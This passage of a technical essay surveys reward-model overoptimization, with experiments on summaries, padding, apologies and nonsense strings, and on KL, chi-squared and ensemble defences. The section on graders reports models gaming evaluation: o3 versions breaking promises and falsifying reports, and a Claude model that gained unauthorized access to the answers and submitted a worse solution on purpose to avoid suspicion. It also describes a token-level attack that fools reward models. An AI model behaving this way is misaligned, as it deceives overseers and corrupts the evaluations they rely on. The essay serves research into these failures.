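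When quality rises and then falls under optimization, the curve alone does not show why it fell. Stiennon and colleagues found this pattern when they optimized ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, with best-of-n selection on ROUGE than with selection on their reward models. ROUGE has no learned weights, so the optimizer had no network errors to exploit, and quality fell because the formula measures the wrong thing.

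Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A regressional effect occurs because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. With bell-curve noise, quality lags behind the score but keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that quality instead falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring outputs if very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality.

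For example, suppose answer quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model measures quality perfectly, except that it adds a bonus of 20 to one in 1,000 answers, chosen at random. The expected quality of the highest-scoring answer is 1.52 among 10 answers, 2.27 among 100, 1.37 among 1,000 and 0.89 among 3,000. It then slowly rises again, because several answers have the bonus and the best of them scores highest. The peak and decline occur even though the errors are unrelated to what the answers contain.

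Random errors can waste optimization, however, but they can't push quality below its starting level. Best-of-n and the tilted distribution both favor higher-scoring outputs, so among outputs with the same error, they favor the better ones. If the errors are independent of quality, this holds at every size of error, and average quality can't fall below the prior's. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves do eventually fall below the starting level. If that extrapolation is right, their reward models must be overrating outputs that are worse than average.

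An extremal effect, in which the proxy stops tracking quality once outputs move far enough from the familiar range, would explain this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation, and warns that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to cause most of the decline in gold reward, and so to be mainly responsible for the coefficient $\beta$ in their fitted curves. They attribute the early gap between the slopes of proxy and gold reward to regressional effects. This interpretation is reasonable, but the curves alone cannot confirm it.

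Causal effects arise when a feature correlates with quality without producing it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of both causal and extremal effects. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a language model can then add words without adding information. The score rises while quality stays flat, much as with random noise. If the answers become so long that the extra words make them worse, the effect becomes extremal.

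We need to look at the text to tell whether a failure fits the adversarial pattern, because its category isn't enough to decide this. Extremal effects, for example, include both quirks of a single network and mistakes that any network would make after training on the same comparisons.

### Summaries, padding and apologies

Stiennon and colleagues optimized a language model to different degrees against an early version of their reward model, which scored summaries of Reddit posts, and had people judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's ratings fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with what people preferred. Because people judged the summaries, the evidence for this decline does not depend on a second reward model.

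One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The rest is a complaint about harm to his fitness and a demand for a change of policy. All eight published examples follow this template. Each includes "negatively effecting", "thoght" and "pls", and six use "stubbornly". Several also contain invented facts. For example, one describes a person who had lost a job and wanted help with motivation as a "kid" who was putting off work for medical reasons.

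Parts of the template exaggerate features of a good summary. It packs in a person, a problem, a reason and a consequence, and many of the original posts do end with a request for help. The misspelling "thoght" is harder to explain by anyone's preferences and looks like a quirk of the reward model.

The summaries are also atypical under the prior. They come from a model with a KL divergence of about 250 nats from the prior, or 5 nats per token if a summary has around 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prior would give the summaries an average log-probability of −5 per token if the optimized model wrote the same one every time, and lower if its output varied. A language model's own samples usually have a log-probability of perhaps −2 or −3 per token. The summaries therefore show two signs of the adversarial pattern: their scores rose while people's ratings fell, and they are very unlikely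 under the prior. Stiennon and colleagues describe the model as overfit to one reward model, but they do not report how a second reward model scored its summaries.

Padding looks different. In other experiments in the same setting, Gao and colleagues saw optimized models give very long answers when short ones would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues measured the underlying bias toward length by asking people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1%). But when the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

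The reward model learned some of this bias from the labellers. On summaries of news articles, always choosing the longer of two summaries would have matched the labellers' choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the reward model. Longer summaries may often have been better, since they can cover more of the article. But an optimizer that adds length for its own sake is still using a real regularity in people's choices, and another network trained on those choices would probably learn it too.

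A more recent case falls between the summaries and the padding. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing until its training collapsed. The paper gives no figures for the case and does not name the reward model. An apology is ordinary, readable text, and it might have accompanied good answers in the training data, for instance where a user had pointed out a mistake. Adding an apology to every answer doesn't improve the answers, so the failure probably began as a causal effect.

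Huang and colleagues also sorted answers by hand into overoptimized and normal ones, then compared the language model's internal activations for each. The average similarity was 0.67 among overoptimized answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. The language model therefore seems to represent something that overoptimized answers have in common. This fits the repetitive template in the summaries, but it doesn't show whether the shared pattern is a quirk of the evaluator or an exaggerated human preference.

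### Nonsense that outscores GPT-5

Readable text can also trigger errors unrelated to its meaning. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the word "Solution", or even a single colon, could make a language model acting as a judge give a high score regardless of the answer's quality. Zhang, Huo and colleagues themselves search for high-scoring text without requiring it to make sense.

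A language model handles text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. Normally, software converts the writing model's numbers into text, then converts that text into the numbers the reward model uses. Zhang and colleagues skipped this conversion and passed the writing model's numbers to a reward model with a different vocabulary. A number that stands for an English word in one vocabulary may stand for a piece of code in the other, so even a fluent answer reaches the reward model as gibberish. They then used reinforcement learning to train the writing model to get higher scores from the reward model.

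The attack targeted two reward models, one built on Llama that ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models and one built on Qwen3 that ranked sixth. The test used 100 prompts with eight outputs each, and compared the outputs' scores with those of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Text | Average score, Qwen3 reward model | Average score, Llama reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 8.12 | 17.48 |
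| Random tokens | −7.94 | −3.42 |
| Strings found by the search | 16.86 | 33.64 |

The strings score higher than the GPT-5 answers 98% of the time with each reward model. They repeat fragments of several languages, scraps of code and tokens reserved for special uses. Random tokens almost never outscore GPT-5's answers, so the reward models do give most nonsense a low score, but they also make rare, very large errors that an optimizer can find.

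The errors also depend on length. When Zhang and colleagues cut the strings to fewer than 1,024 tokens, both reward models gave them low or negative scores. The Llama model's score was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens but rose above 30 at 2,048, the maximum length in training. Human preferences could not plausibly explain such a jump. These strings fit the adversarial pattern better than any other failure here, although only the researchers were deliberately trying to fool the reward models.

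Zhang and colleagues did not test whether nonsense strings that score highly on one reward model also score highly on another, so we can't tell whether a second reward model would detect them. The strings found for the two reward models look different, but each set came from a different writing model and vocabulary, so the difference is weak evidence about whether the reward models share errors.

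### Medium, optimizer or prior?

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to a text replaces, adds or removes a token. Exploits are therefore harder to hide in text than in images. Reward models for text can still make enormous errors, as those in the token search did.

The optimizer does not explain the difference either, since the same algorithm and reward model produced gibberish in one experiment and better answers in another. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment produced the gibberish, used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It received only scores from the reward model, not gradients. Huang and colleagues also ran GRPO against the same Llama-based reward model that ranked first, but with ordinary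 text. Their language model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 29.5% on a benchmark where another language model judges the answers.

The biggest difference is the prior. Huang and colleagues began with a model that wrote sensible answers, and small changes to a sensible answer usually leave it readable. In the token search, the outputs were gibberish to the reward model from the start, with average scores of about −15 and −17, so the optimizer could only replace one kind of gibberish with another. A KL penalty cannot supply the missing prior here, because it only pulls the writing model towards fluent text in that model's own vocabulary, which is nonsense to the reward model.

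The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Huang and colleagues trained on 51,200 answers of at most 512 tokens, whereas the token search used about 800,000 outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The nonsense scores well only when it is very long, so the 512-token limit alone would have blocked this exploit. Some of the strings may also be impossible to deliver in normal use, because they contain reserved tokens that do not appear in ordinary writing.

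The token search is therefore the closest text equivalent of maximizing an image classifier's score from random noise. Both remove the learned distribution of realistic outputs and find things that no person would mistake for what they asked for. This supports Jacob Cannell's view that a prior prevents the worst outputs. But the Reddit summarization model began with a good prior and still ended up writing misspelled complaints, so starting with sensible text is not enough if training continues for long.

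### Models that respond to their graders

In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a stronger model's behavior depends on what it believes about its grader, and calls this dependence reward-seeking. By the paper's definition, a reward-seeking model must represent the grader, and its beliefs about the grader must guide what it does, so merely doing things that score well is not enough.

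Behavior alone usually can't reveal whether a model aims to please its grader or to help its developer, because both aims produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each model and trained them on invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one thing and an OpenAI leadership that wants the opposite, and the other copy's documents swap these preferences. If a behavior is then more common in the copy whose documents describe the grader as rewarding it, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the leadership. The documents have to describe opposing preferences because a model trained only on documents about the grader might reasonably infer that everyone else wants the same thing.

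They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needs the tool to finish a programming task. The table gives the share of test runs in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
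|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late stage. In one late run, the model's written reasoning included the leadership's ban on deception, the inference that the grader would run tests, and a decision to make the promise and break it. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

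Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They compared four stages of training on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, the grader's supposed preference influenced later versions more when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with European law. The influence of those three changed little when they conflicted with one another. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two. They found that none of the other explanations they examined, such as later versions learning more from the documents, could account for the change.

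This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader. It does not show that manipulation causes the decline in any gold-reward curve, because the experiments did not compare proxy reward with gold reward. Siding with a grader also falls short of deceiving it. Højmark and colleagues cite a clearer case of deception, Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. The model submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

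Classifier guidance has no counterpart to this. Guidance leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged, so the model itself proposes the same next step from the same noisy image with or without the classifier. The model has no beliefs about its evaluator that an experimenter could change. When someone uses guidance to fool a classifier, as with AdvDiff, that person is the adversary.

Fine-tuning lets rewards shape an image generator's weights, which can produce exploits such as the misspelled captions on the pictures of turtles. But those captions could arise just because pictures with writing on them scored well in training. An image generator built on a capable language model might one day take its grader into account, but the face generators in the 2022 dispute could not. We therefore can't learn from their pictures how reliable a learned evaluator would be when grading a model that does.

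## How much protection the KL penalty gives

In the main experiment on language models, a KL penalty did not make answers better at a given distance from the prior, though penalties have helped more in training image generators. In theory, the protection depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors, and a penalty that penalized rare outputs more heavily would protect better. Any such penalty also discourages outputs that are good but unlike anything in the prior, and the participants in the 2022 dispute disagreed about how much that matters.

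### A brake on training

Gao and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their main runs and tested it separately, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. Across several penalty strengths, they found that gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the prior. A penalized run followed the same curve as an unpenalized one but settled at a lower KL divergence. They compare this to early stopping, since a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence.

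The penalty did raise the proxy reward at any given KL divergence, as would be expected if it brings training closer to the tilted distribution, which has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. But the gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward was all error.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Even in their runs without the penalty, PPO slowed the drift from the original model by keeping each update small. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

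### Image generators trained with a penalty

*Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports a more favorable result. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a version of Stable Diffusion on two tasks that a program can check. In one, GenEval, the model must draw particular objects in particular numbers, colors and positions. In the other, it must draw a sign with particular words on it. The table compares the original model with models trained with and without a KL penalty. The last three columns show other evaluators' scores on a separate, varied set of prompts, and DeQA measures image quality.

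| Model | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (signs) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Signs, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Signs, penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

The penalty barely lowered the task score and prevented most of the damage to the pictures, although training took longer. When the researchers trained on PickScore instead, quality did not decline even without a penalty, but different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. Adding the penalty prevented this loss of variety.

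These results do not directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who compared runs at the same KL divergence, whereas *Flow-GRPO* compares runs with about the same task score. A penalty that lets a generator reach that score with less drift can improve its pictures even if their quality depends only on drift. This benefits a developer who needs a certain task score, and stopping an unpenalized run early might not provide the same benefit.

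*dFlowGRPO* (2026) also found that a KL penalty reduced reward hacking on GenEval and improved most of the other scores. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which trained a generator on several rewards at once, a moderate penalty raised the final score on the main task because it kept the model from exploiting the easier rewards early in training. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, by contrast, the penalty only delayed faults, which looks much more like the effect of early stopping.

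The KL penalty's benefit may come from a small share of the samples. *GARDO* penalized only the roughly 10% of samples with the most uncertain scores, and found that this was enough to prevent reward hacking. Penalizing every sample slowed learning because it also restrained the model where the proxy reward was accurate.

The protection also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty penalizes a model for producing outputs that were rare under the prior. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called DDRL that reverses the divergence and measures it from the training data, which penalizes the model for failing to produce pictures that the data contain. This should protect variety well but give poor protection against exploits. A model that matches the data 99% of the time and produces a bad picture the other 1% incurs a penalty of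 only about 0.01 nats, however improbable the bad picture was at first.

### Rare errors that are very large

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the usual KL penalty can guarantee a good result when the proxy is true quality plus some error. The answer depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. The paper proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, policies can have arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence.

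For example, suppose the probability of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$ for every $t$ above 1, whatever the quality of the answer. Errors larger than $t$ then average $1.5t$. Now change the model so that it gives such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise answers as before. They add about $\frac{10}{t}\times 1.5t = 15$ to the average proxy reward, whatever $t$ is. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of how much it has grown, and it shrinks as $t$ increases. (The last column is for later.)

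| Threshold $t$ | Probability under the prior | New probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 15.0 | 0.0024 | 10 million |

Gold reward does not change in any row, because the new model selects only for error. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.87, a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats could have raised the average error by at most 0.06.

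Heavy tails also make the tilted distribution's normalizing constant $Z$ infinite, however large the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. The formula for that distribution then fails, and the penalized problem has no best solution.

The word "catastrophic" is a little misleading, because it means that optimization achieves nothing, not that the result is worse than the prior. A tiny KL divergence guarantees that nearly all of the model's answers stay as they were, but it doesn't limit how extreme the few changed answers are. That matters little if the worst possible answer is only somewhat bad, but a great deal if one answer in 10,000 could cause enormous harm.

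The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these policies. The answers in the last row occur once in $10^{15}$ samples, so an optimizer that learns only from its own samples would almost never encounter one. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true quality might grow too.

### Harmless noise and harmful noise

Light-tailed error is harmless if it is also independent of quality. Write the proxy as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. The tilted distribution multiplies each output's probability by

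$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Since $V$ and $X$ are independent under the prior and the weight splits into a factor for each, they stay independent after tilting. So at any given $\beta$, average quality is the same as with a perfect reward model, and it keeps rising as $\beta$ falls. The noise only adds drift that doesn't improve quality.

This argument requires $Z$ to be finite for every $\beta$, so the tails must be thinner than exponential. Kwa and colleagues state their theorem for all light tails, which is too broad because an exponential tail makes $Z$ infinite once $\beta$ is small enough.

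It matters just as much that the evaluator's errors are independent of true quality. In one of the paper's examples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution and the evaluator is right on average at every level of quality. Its errors are normally distributed for answers within one standard deviation of average, and it makes no errors on better or worse ones. As the required score rises, a growing share of the answers that pass are ordinary ones that the evaluator has overrated, because a large error is likelier than exceptional quality. Average quality then approaches 1, not zero as the paper says, because the best of the ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors to pass. Quality still stops improving, even though neither quality nor error has a heavy-tailed distribution.

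Kwa and colleagues think this dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, since outputs with large errors may have features that are actually bad. Another possible explanation, they say, is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models Kwa and colleagues tested.

### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues could not observe errors directly, so they measured the distribution of scores. They tested two reward models, one built on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores were close to a bell curve. Starling's had heavier tails, and the evidence on whether they were truly heavy-tailed was ambiguous. But random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's prior. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores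 looked roughly like a bell curve.

A sample of 16,000 gives little information about answers rarer than 1 in 16,000, so they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model. Giving that answer 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. At the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose from about 1.7 million answers.

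The nonsense strings that later outscored GPT-5 by about 16 points on the Llama-based reward model do not overturn this. They were up to 2,048 tokens long. At 10 nats per token, the figure for the sequence in Kwa's search, producing a string of that length 1% of the time would add roughly 200 nats to the KL divergence and raise the average score by 0.16. Reward models can therefore make huge errors without having heavy tails under a sensible prior, because the prior makes those errors extremely improbable. This is good evidence that a prior prevents gibberish, but it does not show that a prior prevents padding.

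Bounding the reward would rule out heavy tails, but this has a drawback where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward were capped in both directions, it would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Charging more for rare outputs

Another option is to keep the reward and change the penalty. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed using the chi-squared divergence,

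$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_{x\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p$ and the prior gave it a much smaller probability $q$, that answer adds roughly $p\log(p/q)$ to the KL divergence and roughly $p^2/q$ to the chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared penalty therefore grows in proportion to the answer's rarity under the prior, rather than with the logarithm of that rarity as the KL penalty does. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence falls towards zero down the table, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to 10 million.

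This penalty comes with a guarantee. Scale the proxy $U$ and true quality $V$ so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the prior, and let $\rho$ be their correlation there, which must be positive. Then $U = \rho V + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ is the part of the score that is uncorrelated with quality. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of $W$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

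$$E_\pi[V] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(E_\pi[U] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, any gain in proxy reward above 0.6 guarantees a real improvement. The result requires finite variances but not independence, so it covers cases in which the KL penalty guarantees nothing. The correlation only has to hold on ordinary outputs, where developers can measure it.

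In the earlier example with an ordinary answer, a good one and an exploit, the best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's prior probability by a weight that rises linearly with its score, with negative weights set to zero. Gold reward peaks at about 1.97, when the good answer has a probability of 99.6% and the exploit 0.4%, compared with a peak of 0.51 under the KL penalty. Gold reward still collapses if the new penalty is weak enough, so its strength also has to be chosen well.

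Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier criticized KL penalties on an agent's individual actions because one unusual action can lead to a very unusual situation. They argued that developers should instead penalize changes in the situations the agent ends up in. Kwa and colleagues reply that their heavy-tail result also applies to a KL penalty on situations.

Audrey Huang and colleagues, also in 2025, studied the problem using coverage, which measures how well the prior's outputs include those of the policy we hope to match. One such measure is $C = E_\pi[\pi/\pi_0]$, which equals $1+\chi^2$. If the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the prior's outputs is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the policy's outputs is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a policy that always gives an answer the prior gave one time in 100 could have an error of up to 5. For an answer the prior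 gave one time in a million, the limit is 500.

A pessimistic method subtracts an allowance for this possible error from each answer's score before choosing, so a rare answer must outscore the typical ones by more than the evaluator could plausibly be wrong. Huang and colleagues proposed a pessimistic version of best-of-n that, unlike the ordinary one, does not get worse as n grows. But a pessimistic method misses good outputs that the prior covers poorly, because the evaluator has little information about them.

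### How far training falls short of the optimum

All of these guarantees concern ideal solutions, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured how close real training comes to them. They start from an identity for the tilted distribution $\pi^*$:

$$E_{\pi^*}[r] - E_{\pi_0}[r] = \beta\left[D_{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + D_{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\right].$$

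This identity follows from averaging $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) = r/\beta - \log Z$ over $\pi^*$ and over $\pi_0$, then subtracting. Unlike the earlier ceiling of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, it is exact and requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. One can also estimate both sides from the prior's samples, without training.

One study estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence by drawing 10,000 answers per prompt, for one model that summarizes Reddit posts and another trained to answer safely. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout. PPO and GRPO were far below it at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. These results confirm that much of the drift in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not raise the reward, so theorems about the tilted distribution describe best-of-n better than RLHF.

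Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive how much a proxy's errors reduce the gold reward. If the proxy overrates an answer by $\delta$, tilting multiplies that answer's weight by an extra $e^{\delta/\beta}$. For an answer overrated by 2 points, the factor is 7 at $\beta=1$, 55 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 3,000 at $\beta=0.25$. This factor grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. They describe the loss as growing exponentially too, but it levels off once the overrated answers dominate, and there is no loss if the errors are independent of quality. They did not test this result experimentally.

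### Does regularization trade away quality?

In 2022, Leo Gao objected that the prior sacrifices quality for typicality. Gao thought this was tolerable for faces, which are typical of photographs anyway, but not for a powerful AI, because most good futures would look strange to us now.

David Johnston, another commenter, replied that it would be extraordinary, given what is known about machine learning, if every increase in regularization made performance worse. If performance means gold reward, the measurements support Johnston. Once a run has passed its peak, a stronger penalty improves the result. In *Flow-GRPO*, the penalized models made better pictures with almost no loss in task score. Gao's claim is correct for proxy reward at the exact optimum, where a stronger KL penalty can never raise the score.

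The narrower claim that a penalty holds back good but unusual outputs is also correct, but the size of the effect depends on how unusual they are. Making an output certain when the prior gave it a probability $q$ requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$. The original model in *Flow-GRPO* placed objects in the requested positions 24% of the time. Making that certain requires at least 1.4 nats, and the penalized model reached 99%. Training on two to four objects also raised its success rate at drawing five or six from 13% to 48%. An output with a prior probability of $10^{-20}$ would require 46 nats, and no finite divergence is enough for one with a prior probability of zero.

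Jacob Cannell answered that a planning model has to be retrained on its own outputs, and that this would teach it to do new things. Cannell added that people have little trouble planning strange futures. Retraining removes the limit because each new prior can lie a little further from the first. *GARDO* does something similar by updating the target of its penalty so that training does not stall. But a penalty measured from a moving target limits only how fast the model drifts, not how far, so the model can also move gradually into regions where its evaluator is wrong. Retraining therefore answers the objection about novelty but gives up some of the protection.

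### Faces from a generator that has seen none

Suppose someone trains a diffusion model on every kind of picture except those with faces, then uses classifier guidance to get faces from it. Gao also predicted that good faces would be very fiddly or impossible to get this way, and that the results would be weird and nightmarish.

OpenAI researchers had run something close to this experiment ten months earlier. They trained a small version of *GLIDE* (2021), a text-to-image diffusion model, after removing pictures of people from its training data to make it harder to misuse. By itself, this model produced no recognizable images of people, even with prompts meant to elicit them. The researchers then guided it with CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption and whose training data included many pictures of people. With prompts such as "a happy person", the guided model produced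 some face-like objects and recognizable expressions. A public diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which contains some people, often gave more recognizable results with the same guidance.

This partly supports Gao's prediction. Guidance added something face-like that the generator did not produce on its own, but nothing like the ordinary faces that started the dispute. Several other things, however, could explain the poor results. The generator had only 300 million parameters. It also drew simple symbols, such as an orange triangle, less faithfully than a model of the same size trained on the full data, although nobody had filtered those symbols out. The filter removed whole people and human-like objects, not just faces. It was also designed to miss up to 1% of the pictures it should have caught, so some faces may have remained.

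The guide was also poor. The public version of CLIP had not been trained on noisy pictures. Even a version that had been, when used to guide the full GLIDE model, raised CLIP scores more than classifier-free guidance did, but human judges preferred the classifier-free pictures. Their ratings imply that they would judge the classifier-free picture more realistic about 71% of the time and a better match for its caption about 62% of the time. The researchers suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples. This is a clear case of a good prior failing to correct an evaluator's errors. It also makes the missing-faces result harder to interpret, because the same guide might have spoiled faces that the generator could otherwise have made.

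Guidance works much better when the missing content lies between examples in the generator's training data. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024) trained diffusion models only on extreme examples, such as celebrities who were clearly smiling or clearly not. With classifier guidance, the models produced the mild smiles missing from their training data. The method also worked for age and hair color. But a mild smile requires no new parts, while a generator trained only on animals and objects would have to produce the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth in a human face with only the classifier's gradient to direct it.

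A cleaner test would be to train two generators of the same size on equally large sets of pictures, one with faces and one without, and guide both with the same classifier, trained on noisy pictures of faces. If only the generator trained without faces produced monsters, the cause would be the missing prior, not the classifier.

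## Ensembles and hardened evaluators

If an optimizer gets high scores by finding mistakes particular to one reward model, a second reward model should catch many of them. In experiments, combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble reduces overoptimization. But ensembles fail where their members make the same mistakes, and reward models trained on the same comparisons share many mistakes. Developers can also repair a single reward model by training it on answers it has overrated. This makes RLHF more stable, although in one test some overoptimization remained after four rounds of retraining.

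### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose a developer trains three reward models, A, B and C, on the same comparisons. The simplest ensemble score is the mean. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest of the three scores. Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes answers on which the reward models disagree. With $k$ reward models, scores $r_i$ and mean $\bar r$, it is

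$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The table applies the three rules to four invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | A | B | C | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Better but unusual | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| Exploits an error in A | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.00 | 0.0 | −3.33 |
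| Padded | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.20 | 3.0 | 3.19 |

Without the padded answer, the mean picks the exploit, because A's error is large enough to outweigh the other two scores. The two conservative rules reject the exploit, but they also reject the unusual answer and choose the merely good one. A KL penalty has a similar drawback, except that it penalizes rarity, while these rules penalize disagreement among the reward models. With the padded answer included, all three rules choose it, because all three reward models overrate it.

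### A test with a gold model

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using an open-source version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the gold scores, and the language model had 1.4 billion parameters. Each ensemble contained five proxies, fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the layer that produces the score and in the order of the training data. Since human labellers often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped.

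The main results are for proxies with 44 million parameters. With best-of-n, all three rules achieved higher final gold reward than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Gold reward declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but never under the two conservative rules. The test stopped at 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, so it does not rule out a later decline.

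Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated the rest without notably lowering gold reward. With a single proxy and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward significantly.

The variance within the ensemble may explain why the conservative rules work. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5 times when PPO optimized the mean, but only about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Optimizing the mean pushed the language model towards answers on which the proxies disagreed, as expected if it was exploiting the errors of individual proxies. This is good evidence that much of the overoptimization in this setting comes from errors specific to one evaluator, since the proxies disagreed even though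 they differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

However, the synthetic labels make ensembles look better than they might with human labels, because any error the proxies learned from the gold model counts as quality.

### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion using human annotations. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the text sample each copy learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

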